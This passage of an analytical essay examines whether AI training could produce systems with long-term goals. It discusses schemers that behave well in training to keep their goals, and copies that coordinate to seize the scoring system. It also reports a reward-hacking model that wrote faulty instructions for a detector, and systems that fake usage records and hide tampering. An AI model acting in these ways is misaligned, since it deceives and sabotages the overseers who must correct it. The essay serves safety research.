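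The evidence for this route is mostly an analogy with human evolution, which produced some people who care about a future far beyond anything it selected for. Carlsmith attributes this partly to reflection, in which people try to turn messy impulses into coherent aims. He is wary of expecting the same from AI systems, because many people never reflect this way and many who do still choose short-term goals.

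### Imitating someone who plans ahead

A language model learns from text by people who plan decades ahead. If it takes on the character of a company founder, it might adopt the founder's ambitions as well as the writing style. Training would not need to reward distant results, because the longer goal horizon would come from the data. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude told Anthropic employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a tie. This is evidence that human self-descriptions carry over to AI assistants, but not that lasting goals do.

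Some researchers hope to use imitation for safety. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Evan Hubinger argues for a system whose objective concerns only its own outputs. It might try to match what a trustworthy person would say if they could consult many copies of themselves. Such a system would produce far-sighted advice but have no reason of its own to gather resources or deceive anyone.

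Commenters doubted that the advice and the safety could go together. A faithful copy of a process that sometimes deceives people will deceive them in the same circumstances, and a copy too crude to reproduce the deception may also be too crude to reproduce the planning. Hubinger accepts the point about faithful copies, and answers that developers should choose to imitate something that wouldn't deceive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such proposals, objected that the copies would be too imperfect to trust with large amounts of work. Neither side disputes that myopic training can produce far-sighted behaviour in this way, but they disagree about whether the dangers come with it.

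### Cooperation between copies

An agent that cares only about the present can still help its successors if it believes that they all reason alike. In Krueger and colleagues' game, such an agent could treat its current choice as evidence about its previous one. If it cooperates, it probably cooperated last time and will get 0, whereas if it defects, it probably defected last time and will get −0.5. It therefore cooperates to get a higher present reward, so its goal horizon is still a single step, even though cooperating benefits only the next step.

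Training normally discourages agents from reasoning about their copies, because the previous move has already happened and defecting adds half a point whatever that move was. Carlsmith compares ordinary policy gradients to causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes. Agents could still reason about their copies after training ends, when no further updates correct them.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers how this might affect MONA. MONA scores each action separately, so it favours a system that wants a high score for its current action rather than a high total for the episode. This should make a takeover harder, because a system can do very little in one action. To carry out a takeover over many actions, it would have to take risks early on and rely on its later self to pass back some of the reward. But once it controlled the scoring system, it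 would give up almost nothing by passing back the reward, so even slight concern for its earlier selves might be enough to make it do so.

A system might instead regard all its copies as itself. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) points out that people usually write about an AI model as one thing with one name, and that developers train a consistent character into it. A model that learns to want reward may then want it for every copy with the same weights. That would lengthen its goal horizon, since other copies will be running long after its own episode ends.

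A little evidence supports this. Researchers trained a model to exploit flawed rewards, then asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect such behaviour. The model wrote faulty instructions, although nobody was going to use the classifier on it in that episode. But the researchers had trained the model specifically to exploit rewards, so the result is weak evidence about how often ordinary training would produce the same motive.

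### Caring about the future to survive training

Hubinger has described how training might actively create a longer goal horizon, rather than tolerate one or supply it by accident, as in the routes so far. Suppose that a developer rewards a system for collecting stamps of any colour, but the system wants only blue ones. It knows that it is in training and that training will change it if it performs badly. If it cares only about the current episode, it passes up red and green stamps and gets a low reward. If it cared about blue stamps for ever, it would have a reason to collect every colour now, to keep its goal and pursue blue stamps later. The longer goal horizon would earn more reward within the episode, so training could favour it.

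Carlsmith uses the term *schemer* for a system that performs well in training in order to gain power later. He writes in the section of his report titled *The goal-guarding hypothesis* that such a system must understand its situation, have a beyond-episode goal, and conclude that aiming for reward now is the best way to achieve that goal.

Hubinger's route is difficult mainly because gradient descent changes a network in tiny steps, and each step must usually improve the reward. If the system cared about blue stamps for one extra hour, it would probably still be in training when that hour ended, so it would have no reason to hide its preference and would earn no more reward than before. Carlsmith compares this to making tiny changes in the brain of a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family, hoping to make him devote himself to the distant future. He doubts that this would work,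 but doesn't rule out the equivalent for a neural network. People once found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve through small improvements, and training can change a network's many weights.

This route is more plausible if the system already has a weak long-term drive among many others. Once that drive produces good performance in training, each small increase in its influence could raise the reward. Training can also correct the stamp collector in other ways, such as making it want stamps of every colour. We don't know which correction would be easiest for a real network.

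### Predictions that influence their own truth

A predictor can steer the world without looking beyond a single step. Suppose a forecaster announces each morning how likely a bank is to fail that day, and the bank's customers listen. If the forecaster says 50 per cent, some customers withdraw their money and the bank fails half the time. If it says 99 per cent, nearly everyone panics and the bank fails 99 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but with the usual logarithmic score, the average loss is 0.69 for the first and 0.06 for the second, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. A forecaster that chooses its announcement to get the best score will say 99 per cent and cause the bank to fail.

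Setting γ to 0 doesn't prevent this, because the forecast, the failure and the score all occur in the same step. But in Krueger and colleagues' test with two numbers, the benefit came only at the next step, so myopic training without an outer loop hid the incentive. Myopia and indifference to the consequences of one's outputs are separate properties, and a system can have either one alone.

| | Indifferent to the effects of its outputs | Chooses outputs for their effects |
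|---|---|---|
| **Counts only the present step** | A predictor trained one step at a time on fixed records | The forecaster that causes the bank to fail |
| **Counts later steps** | A language model that prepares information for later words in a fixed text | An agent that takes a key to open a box |

Training on fixed records gives a predictor, including a language model, no reward for steering outcomes. If people react to the forecasts during training, whether steering is rewarded depends largely on how the updates are calculated. Updates that treat each day's outcome as unaffected by the forecast move the forecast towards whatever happens, so it could settle at either 50 or 99 per cent. Updates that reinforce whole announcements according to their scores would favour 99 per cent, as would an outer loop that kept the forecasters with the best records.

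### When looking ahead costs nothing

The general argument against most of these routes is that training penalises any sacrifice of present reward. A system that writes letters to posterity, cooperates with its successors or holds out for blue stamps scores worse than one that doesn't. Even thinking about the distant future uses computation that could have gone to the task. Carlsmith considers this the most important reason not to expect beyond-episode goals.

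Short-horizon training penalises a long-horizon goal only if the goal changes behaviour in training. If a coin collector never has a chance to exchange coins now for coins later, caring about later coins doesn't reduce its reward. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* suggests that current training mostly keeps episodes apart in this way, so there may be little pressure against wanting reward for other copies. The pressure would grow if episodes affected one another. For example, a developer might train a model to confess to cheating in a separate episode after the task. A model that wanted to protect future rewards might keep quiet and lose the reward for confessing.

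Such a penalty could remove the model's longer goal or teach the model to hide it until training is over. The post's lead author thinks removal is more likely in the near future, partly because models' sense of which copies count as themselves seems easy to change, and partly because models are not yet good at protecting their goals. For a model that wants reward for its own sake, the author tentatively gives a 55 per cent chance that it wants reward only for the current episode, a 25 per cent chance that it wants reward beyond the episode and hides this to preserve its goals, and a 20 per cent chance that it wants reward beyond the episode but doesn't hide this.

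The penalty also disappears when training ends. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *behavioural selection model* tries to predict which motives will still be influential at that point, by asking which of them lead to behaviour that training and developers select. As Redwood Research summarises it, three kinds of system could all do about equally well:

- *fitness-seekers*, which want reward, or want to be selected for use, for its own sake;
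- *schemers*, which want to be selected because this would help them achieve a long-term goal;
- *kludges*, which have a collection of narrower motives that happen to produce the right behaviour in training.

A schemer needs some way to check whether good behaviour still serves its long-term goal. If training never gives it a reason to behave differently, this reasoning is never useful during training and might gradually disappear, leaving a system that just wants to be selected. This is a reason to expect fewer schemers, but developers' own tests may favour them. A system that wants reward only for the current episode would take a large reward for misbehaving, even if its developers had honestly told it that they were testing it. A far-sighted system would refuse the reward in order to be deployed. Developers who keep rejecting systems that fail such tests could end up with one that has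 learned to pass them.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what AI systems want. Systems that keep memories and exchange messages could change one another's motives during deployment. Redwood Research suspects that long-term goals would have an advantage in this process, because a system that wants only its current reward has little reason to pass that wish on.

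Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of a short goal horizon. *From personas to intentions* argues that researchers need to look inside models and to intervene in ways that make competing explanations predict different behaviour. To test a model's planning horizon this way, researchers could give it an easy way to affect later episodes, such as a note that other copies will read, and vary only whether the note could bring those copies more reward. A model whose goals don't extend past its own episode should write much the same note in both cases.

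## Whether long-term work needs long-horizon training

Developers will rely on short-horizon training only if it produces systems that can do the work they want, and much of that work is long-term, such as running a company or a research programme. If this work requires training that credits actions for their distant results, competition will push developers towards such training despite its risks. Developers can more easily avoid long optimisation horizons if systems trained on nearer rewards can do the work almost as well.

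### The case for short-term systems

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that short-term systems may be enough. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a powerful AI system with long-term goals. But they think people would lose control to it only if systems with long-term goals were the only powerful ones in several key domains. Otherwise, people could use their own short-term systems to help secure computer networks and watch for attacks.

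Designing a bridge, for example, is a short-term goal in this sense, because people can judge the design on its own merits. A strategy for growing a company over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

Barak and Edelman first argue that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy, because its advantage in prediction shrinks over longer periods. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple one over a few days, but less so further ahead, and they expect the same of business and politics. An AI engineer might easily outdo a human engineer, while an AI chief executive might do little better than a human one with AI advisers.

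They support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors. This is weak evidence, because people become chief executives for many reasons, and the scores can't show what a far more capable executive would achieve. Edelman, posting as benedelman, later agreed that this might be the essay's weakest point.

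A commenter on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* gives a better version of the argument. The best possible forecast probably takes more skill to make the further ahead it looks, but the extra skill matters less because even the best long-range forecast is poor. Intelligence would then help most with medium-range forecasts. But a long-term goal doesn't always require a detailed long-term forecast. Money and computing power are useful in many futures, and an agent can revise its plans as events unfold. Another commenter points out that a system with no advantage in long-term planning could use short-term plans in areas where it does have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks.

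The second argument is about training. If every action has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a distant reward falls exponentially with the number of actions. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, even for use on long tasks. They also expected most of a system's abilities to come from training rather than from experience on the job. By their estimate, a worker reads about 2 million tokens a year, so a trillion tokens of training data would take half a million years to read. (The essay says 5 million, which seems to be a slip.)

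They give the example of a programming system that also writes the tests for its own later programs. They argue that if training rewards each task separately, the system has no reason to write a bad test now to make later tasks easier. The MONA programming experiment described earlier supports this, since the model learned to write trivial tests only when the later program's score counted towards the reward for writing the tests.

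However, the essay's description of reinforcement learning is out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that its success had been very limited outside games and other simple settings, but developers now use it on language models despite the difficulty of learning from distant rewards.

### Short reasoning about distant questions

One critic in the online discussion agreed that AI systems would be comparatively better at short tasks, but thought that most long-horizon planning applies short reasoning to questions about the distant future. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a factory that will open in five years. Someone has to estimate demand, compare sites and check the budget for mistakes. Each job takes hours or days, and a competent reader can judge much of the result straight away.

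A system could therefore learn to make five-year plans without being trained on results that take five years to arrive. Language models already contain a good deal of knowledge about how events unfold over years, although their first stage of training scores them one token at a time. The critic was less sure about work such as forming new concepts or understanding a subject deeply, which may need training over longer horizons.

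This reply supports the view that developers don't need long optimisation horizons, but it makes short-horizon training less reassuring. If a system can already reason about the distant future, a little more training might be enough to make it act on that reasoning. It could cause harm without being better than people at long-term strategy, as long as it was much better at short tasks.

The same critic described how developers could accidentally lengthen a system's goal horizon. Suppose they reward a programming system for how well its code performs in the first hour after release, and the system learns to fake the usage records. The developers discover this a month later, label the faking as bad behaviour and train the system against it. The system might learn not to tamper with records at all, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that people will later discover. In the second case,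 it has to care about what happens after the first hour.

Selection could also produce systems with long-term goals, even without long-horizon training. If 5 per cent of systems had long-term goals and the rest had short-term ones, the short-term systems would take opportunities to tamper and get caught. Developers would then keep the 5 per cent with long-term goals.

Edelman objects that companies would have to ignore the problem. He expects some tampering to come to light even if the systems are very good at hiding it, and thinks the companies that use them would bear much of the cost. That would give companies a good reason to act when tampering is expensive. The objection is less convincing if retraining cheaply removes the visible problem, because a company may then care little which lesson the system learned.

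Edelman also considers systems that perform well in training only to protect some other long-term goal, which he finds speculative but plausible. He expects a system that just pursues the short-term result to perform better, because training can improve its methods over many episodes, whereas the deceptive system has to work out within each episode how to get a good score. He adds that such deception would have to arise extremely consistently for every powerful system to have long-term goals. This is a fair defence of the essay's main claim, though a few such systems could still be dangerous.

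### Tasks too long and too hard for people

Developers often want systems to take account of the distant future even when training them on short interactions. Carlsmith points out that a developer who trains a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. He also expects strong demand for systems that pursue goals such as maximising a company's profit over a year. But he doesn't think all important work requires such goals. Much AI safety research consists of fairly short tasks, such as finding bugs, running experiments and testing security.

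The same part of *Scheming AIs* considers the objection that some necessary tasks may be both long-term and beyond human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, have argued that preventing anyone from building a catastrophic AI system may require a very ambitious act. According to the objection, if people can't do this themselves, they need a superhuman system that optimises for long-term results, which is the kind they have most reason to fear.

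Carlsmith replies that people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced. In his example, someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system suggests one step at a time and optimises only for the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the person can tell which steps are good, the system's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars. The person then reaches a long-term goal with superhuman help from a system that has no long-term goal of its own.

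The reply depends on the person being able to check the steps. If the system can persuade the person to reward bad plans, it will produce plans that look good and fail. Carlsmith notes that such plans are still different from plans designed to give the system power. But failure could be serious if the task was to prevent a catastrophe. Some tasks may also be too hard for people to check at all.

He accepts other doubts too. Developers may not have enough control over a system's goals to keep them short-term, and someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one. Training long-horizon systems directly might also work better. (MONA's own designers accept that their method may cost some performance.)

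### What longer task horizons show

AI systems can now complete far longer tasks than they could in 2022. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. This task length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

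In March 2026, METR corrected its time-horizon estimates, lowering those for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats METR's trend as a measurement rather than a settled law. Researchers disagree about whether results are comparable across generations of models and whether they carry over to messier work. The survey also finds that the same model can often complete longer tasks with a better *harness*, the software that runs its tools, stores its notes and helps it recover from errors.

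A longer task horizon may simply reflect fewer mistakes. Suppose any mistake causes the system to fail the task, and its mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 69-step task about half the time. If its accuracy rises to 99.9 per cent, it completes a 693-step task about half the time. Its task horizon has grown tenfold, but it may plan no further ahead when it chooses each step.

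These measurements also don't show the system's goal horizon, because the tester supplies the goal and the test ends once the system has succeeded or failed. A system that cares about nothing after that point could do just as well as one that cares about the next century.

### How much nearer rewards can teach

Researchers are also finding ways to train agents on long tasks by rewarding them before the task ends. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) present one such method, BEACON, in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. They tested it partly in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object. At the end of training with GRPO, the usual method, 39 per cent of attempts achieved part of the task but earned no reward because they failed overall.

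BEACON divides each attempt at *milestones*, such as picking up an object. If a segment ends in a milestone, every action in it gets a reward, which shrinks by 5 per cent for each step before the milestone. An action ten steps earlier gets about 60 per cent of the full amount. Training compares this reward with the average reward per step among attempts that reached the same milestone, so a later failure doesn't count against a good early action. BEACON then adds GRPO's usual comparison of final results.

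With a model of 1.5 billion weights, BEACON succeeded on 92.9 per cent of long ALFWorld tasks, compared with 53.5 per cent for GRPO. On short tasks, the success rates were 96.8 and 76.7 per cent. "Long" here means only that the best solution takes more than seven steps. For every method tested, the result for long tasks is identical to the result for tasks that involve picking up two objects, so the comparison may rest on that one type of task. Wang and colleagues used one random seed and 128 test attempts in all, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

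To see how much the nearer rewards can do by themselves, Wang and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn.

| Rewards used in training | Success in ALFWorld | Success in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones and final result | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Milestones only | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| Final result only (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |

Rewarding milestones alone worked better than rewarding the final result alone in WebShop, a simulated online shop, but far worse in ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues explain that milestone rewards can reinforce actions that achieve an intermediate goal but later cause the task to fail. The full method corrects this by also rewarding the final result, so its optimisation horizon is still as long as the episode.

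Nearer rewards can replace distant ones only if they track what eventually matters. In BEACON, placing milestones at random raised success in ALFWorld to 74.2 per cent, hardly better than GRPO. Good milestones required knowledge of each task, since the researchers had to write detectors for events such as a successful pick-up. Identifying which events in a company's first year are milestones towards its success in the tenth would be much harder. An overseer who could judge whether a milestone was worth reaching might correct some badly chosen milestones without waiting for the final result, as in MONA, but BEACON doesn't test this.

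### Long plans from short-horizon parts

A system can also pursue a distant outcome when none of its parts does. Suppose a company wants to enter a new market within three years. One model writes a plan, a second carries out this week's tasks, and a third checks the results. A shared file stores the goal, the plan and what has happened. Each Monday the first model reads the file and revises the plan. Developers may have trained each model only to do its own job, with rewards that arrive within minutes.

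The whole system can still satisfy the horizon premise. Its choices this week depend on an outcome three years away, and it will change course to reach that outcome if something goes wrong. The long goal horizon comes from the sentence in the file that states the goal and from the software that keeps returning to that goal. People could change the goal by editing the sentence, which is much easier than changing a goal in a network's weights.

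The plan may also be easier to inspect. Barak and Edelman contrast an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which its managers can understand and check. The chief executive might follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess move whose only justification is a huge tree of possible replies. A system that must pass written plans between its parts is more like the adviser, if the plans contain the real reasons for what it does.

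Training can weaken that condition. If developers reward the parts together for the final result, the optimisation horizon becomes long again, even though each part still does a small job. If they also penalise any step in the plan that people dislike, the parts may learn to describe the same scheme in more acceptable words. The critic in the 2022 discussion raised this concern and doubted that people could rely on models to check one another. He compared the people overseeing the models to laypeople supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good today.

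Another commenter on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* observed that engineers had repeatedly found narrow solutions to problems that once seemed to require general intelligence. A third replied that narrow systems were useful while nobody knew how to build powerful agents, but that such agents might easily outperform them once someone did. Settling the disagreement requires comparing how the two kinds of system perform on the same work.

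### What a fair comparison would need

To show that short-horizon training is competitive with long-horizon training, researchers would have to train the same starting model both ways, with the same computing power and tools, and compare the results on increasingly long tasks. A small gap on ten-step tasks might not stay small on thousand-step tasks, so the important measurement is how quickly the gap grows. Some tasks would have to include early choices whose value appears only much later, because otherwise a system could do well just by avoiding mistakes.

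The short-horizon system would also have to get its rewards without waiting for distant results, and the comparison should include the cost of the people or models who supply those rewards. The method could work perfectly and still be too expensive if an expert had to spend an hour judging each step. Some tasks should be ones the overseers can't do themselves, to test whether recognising good steps is enough.

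Finally, researchers would have to check that no outer loop had selected the system for its long-term results. If a company assembles a hundred systems and keeps the one that makes the most profit after a year, that system's success is evidence that long-horizon selection works.
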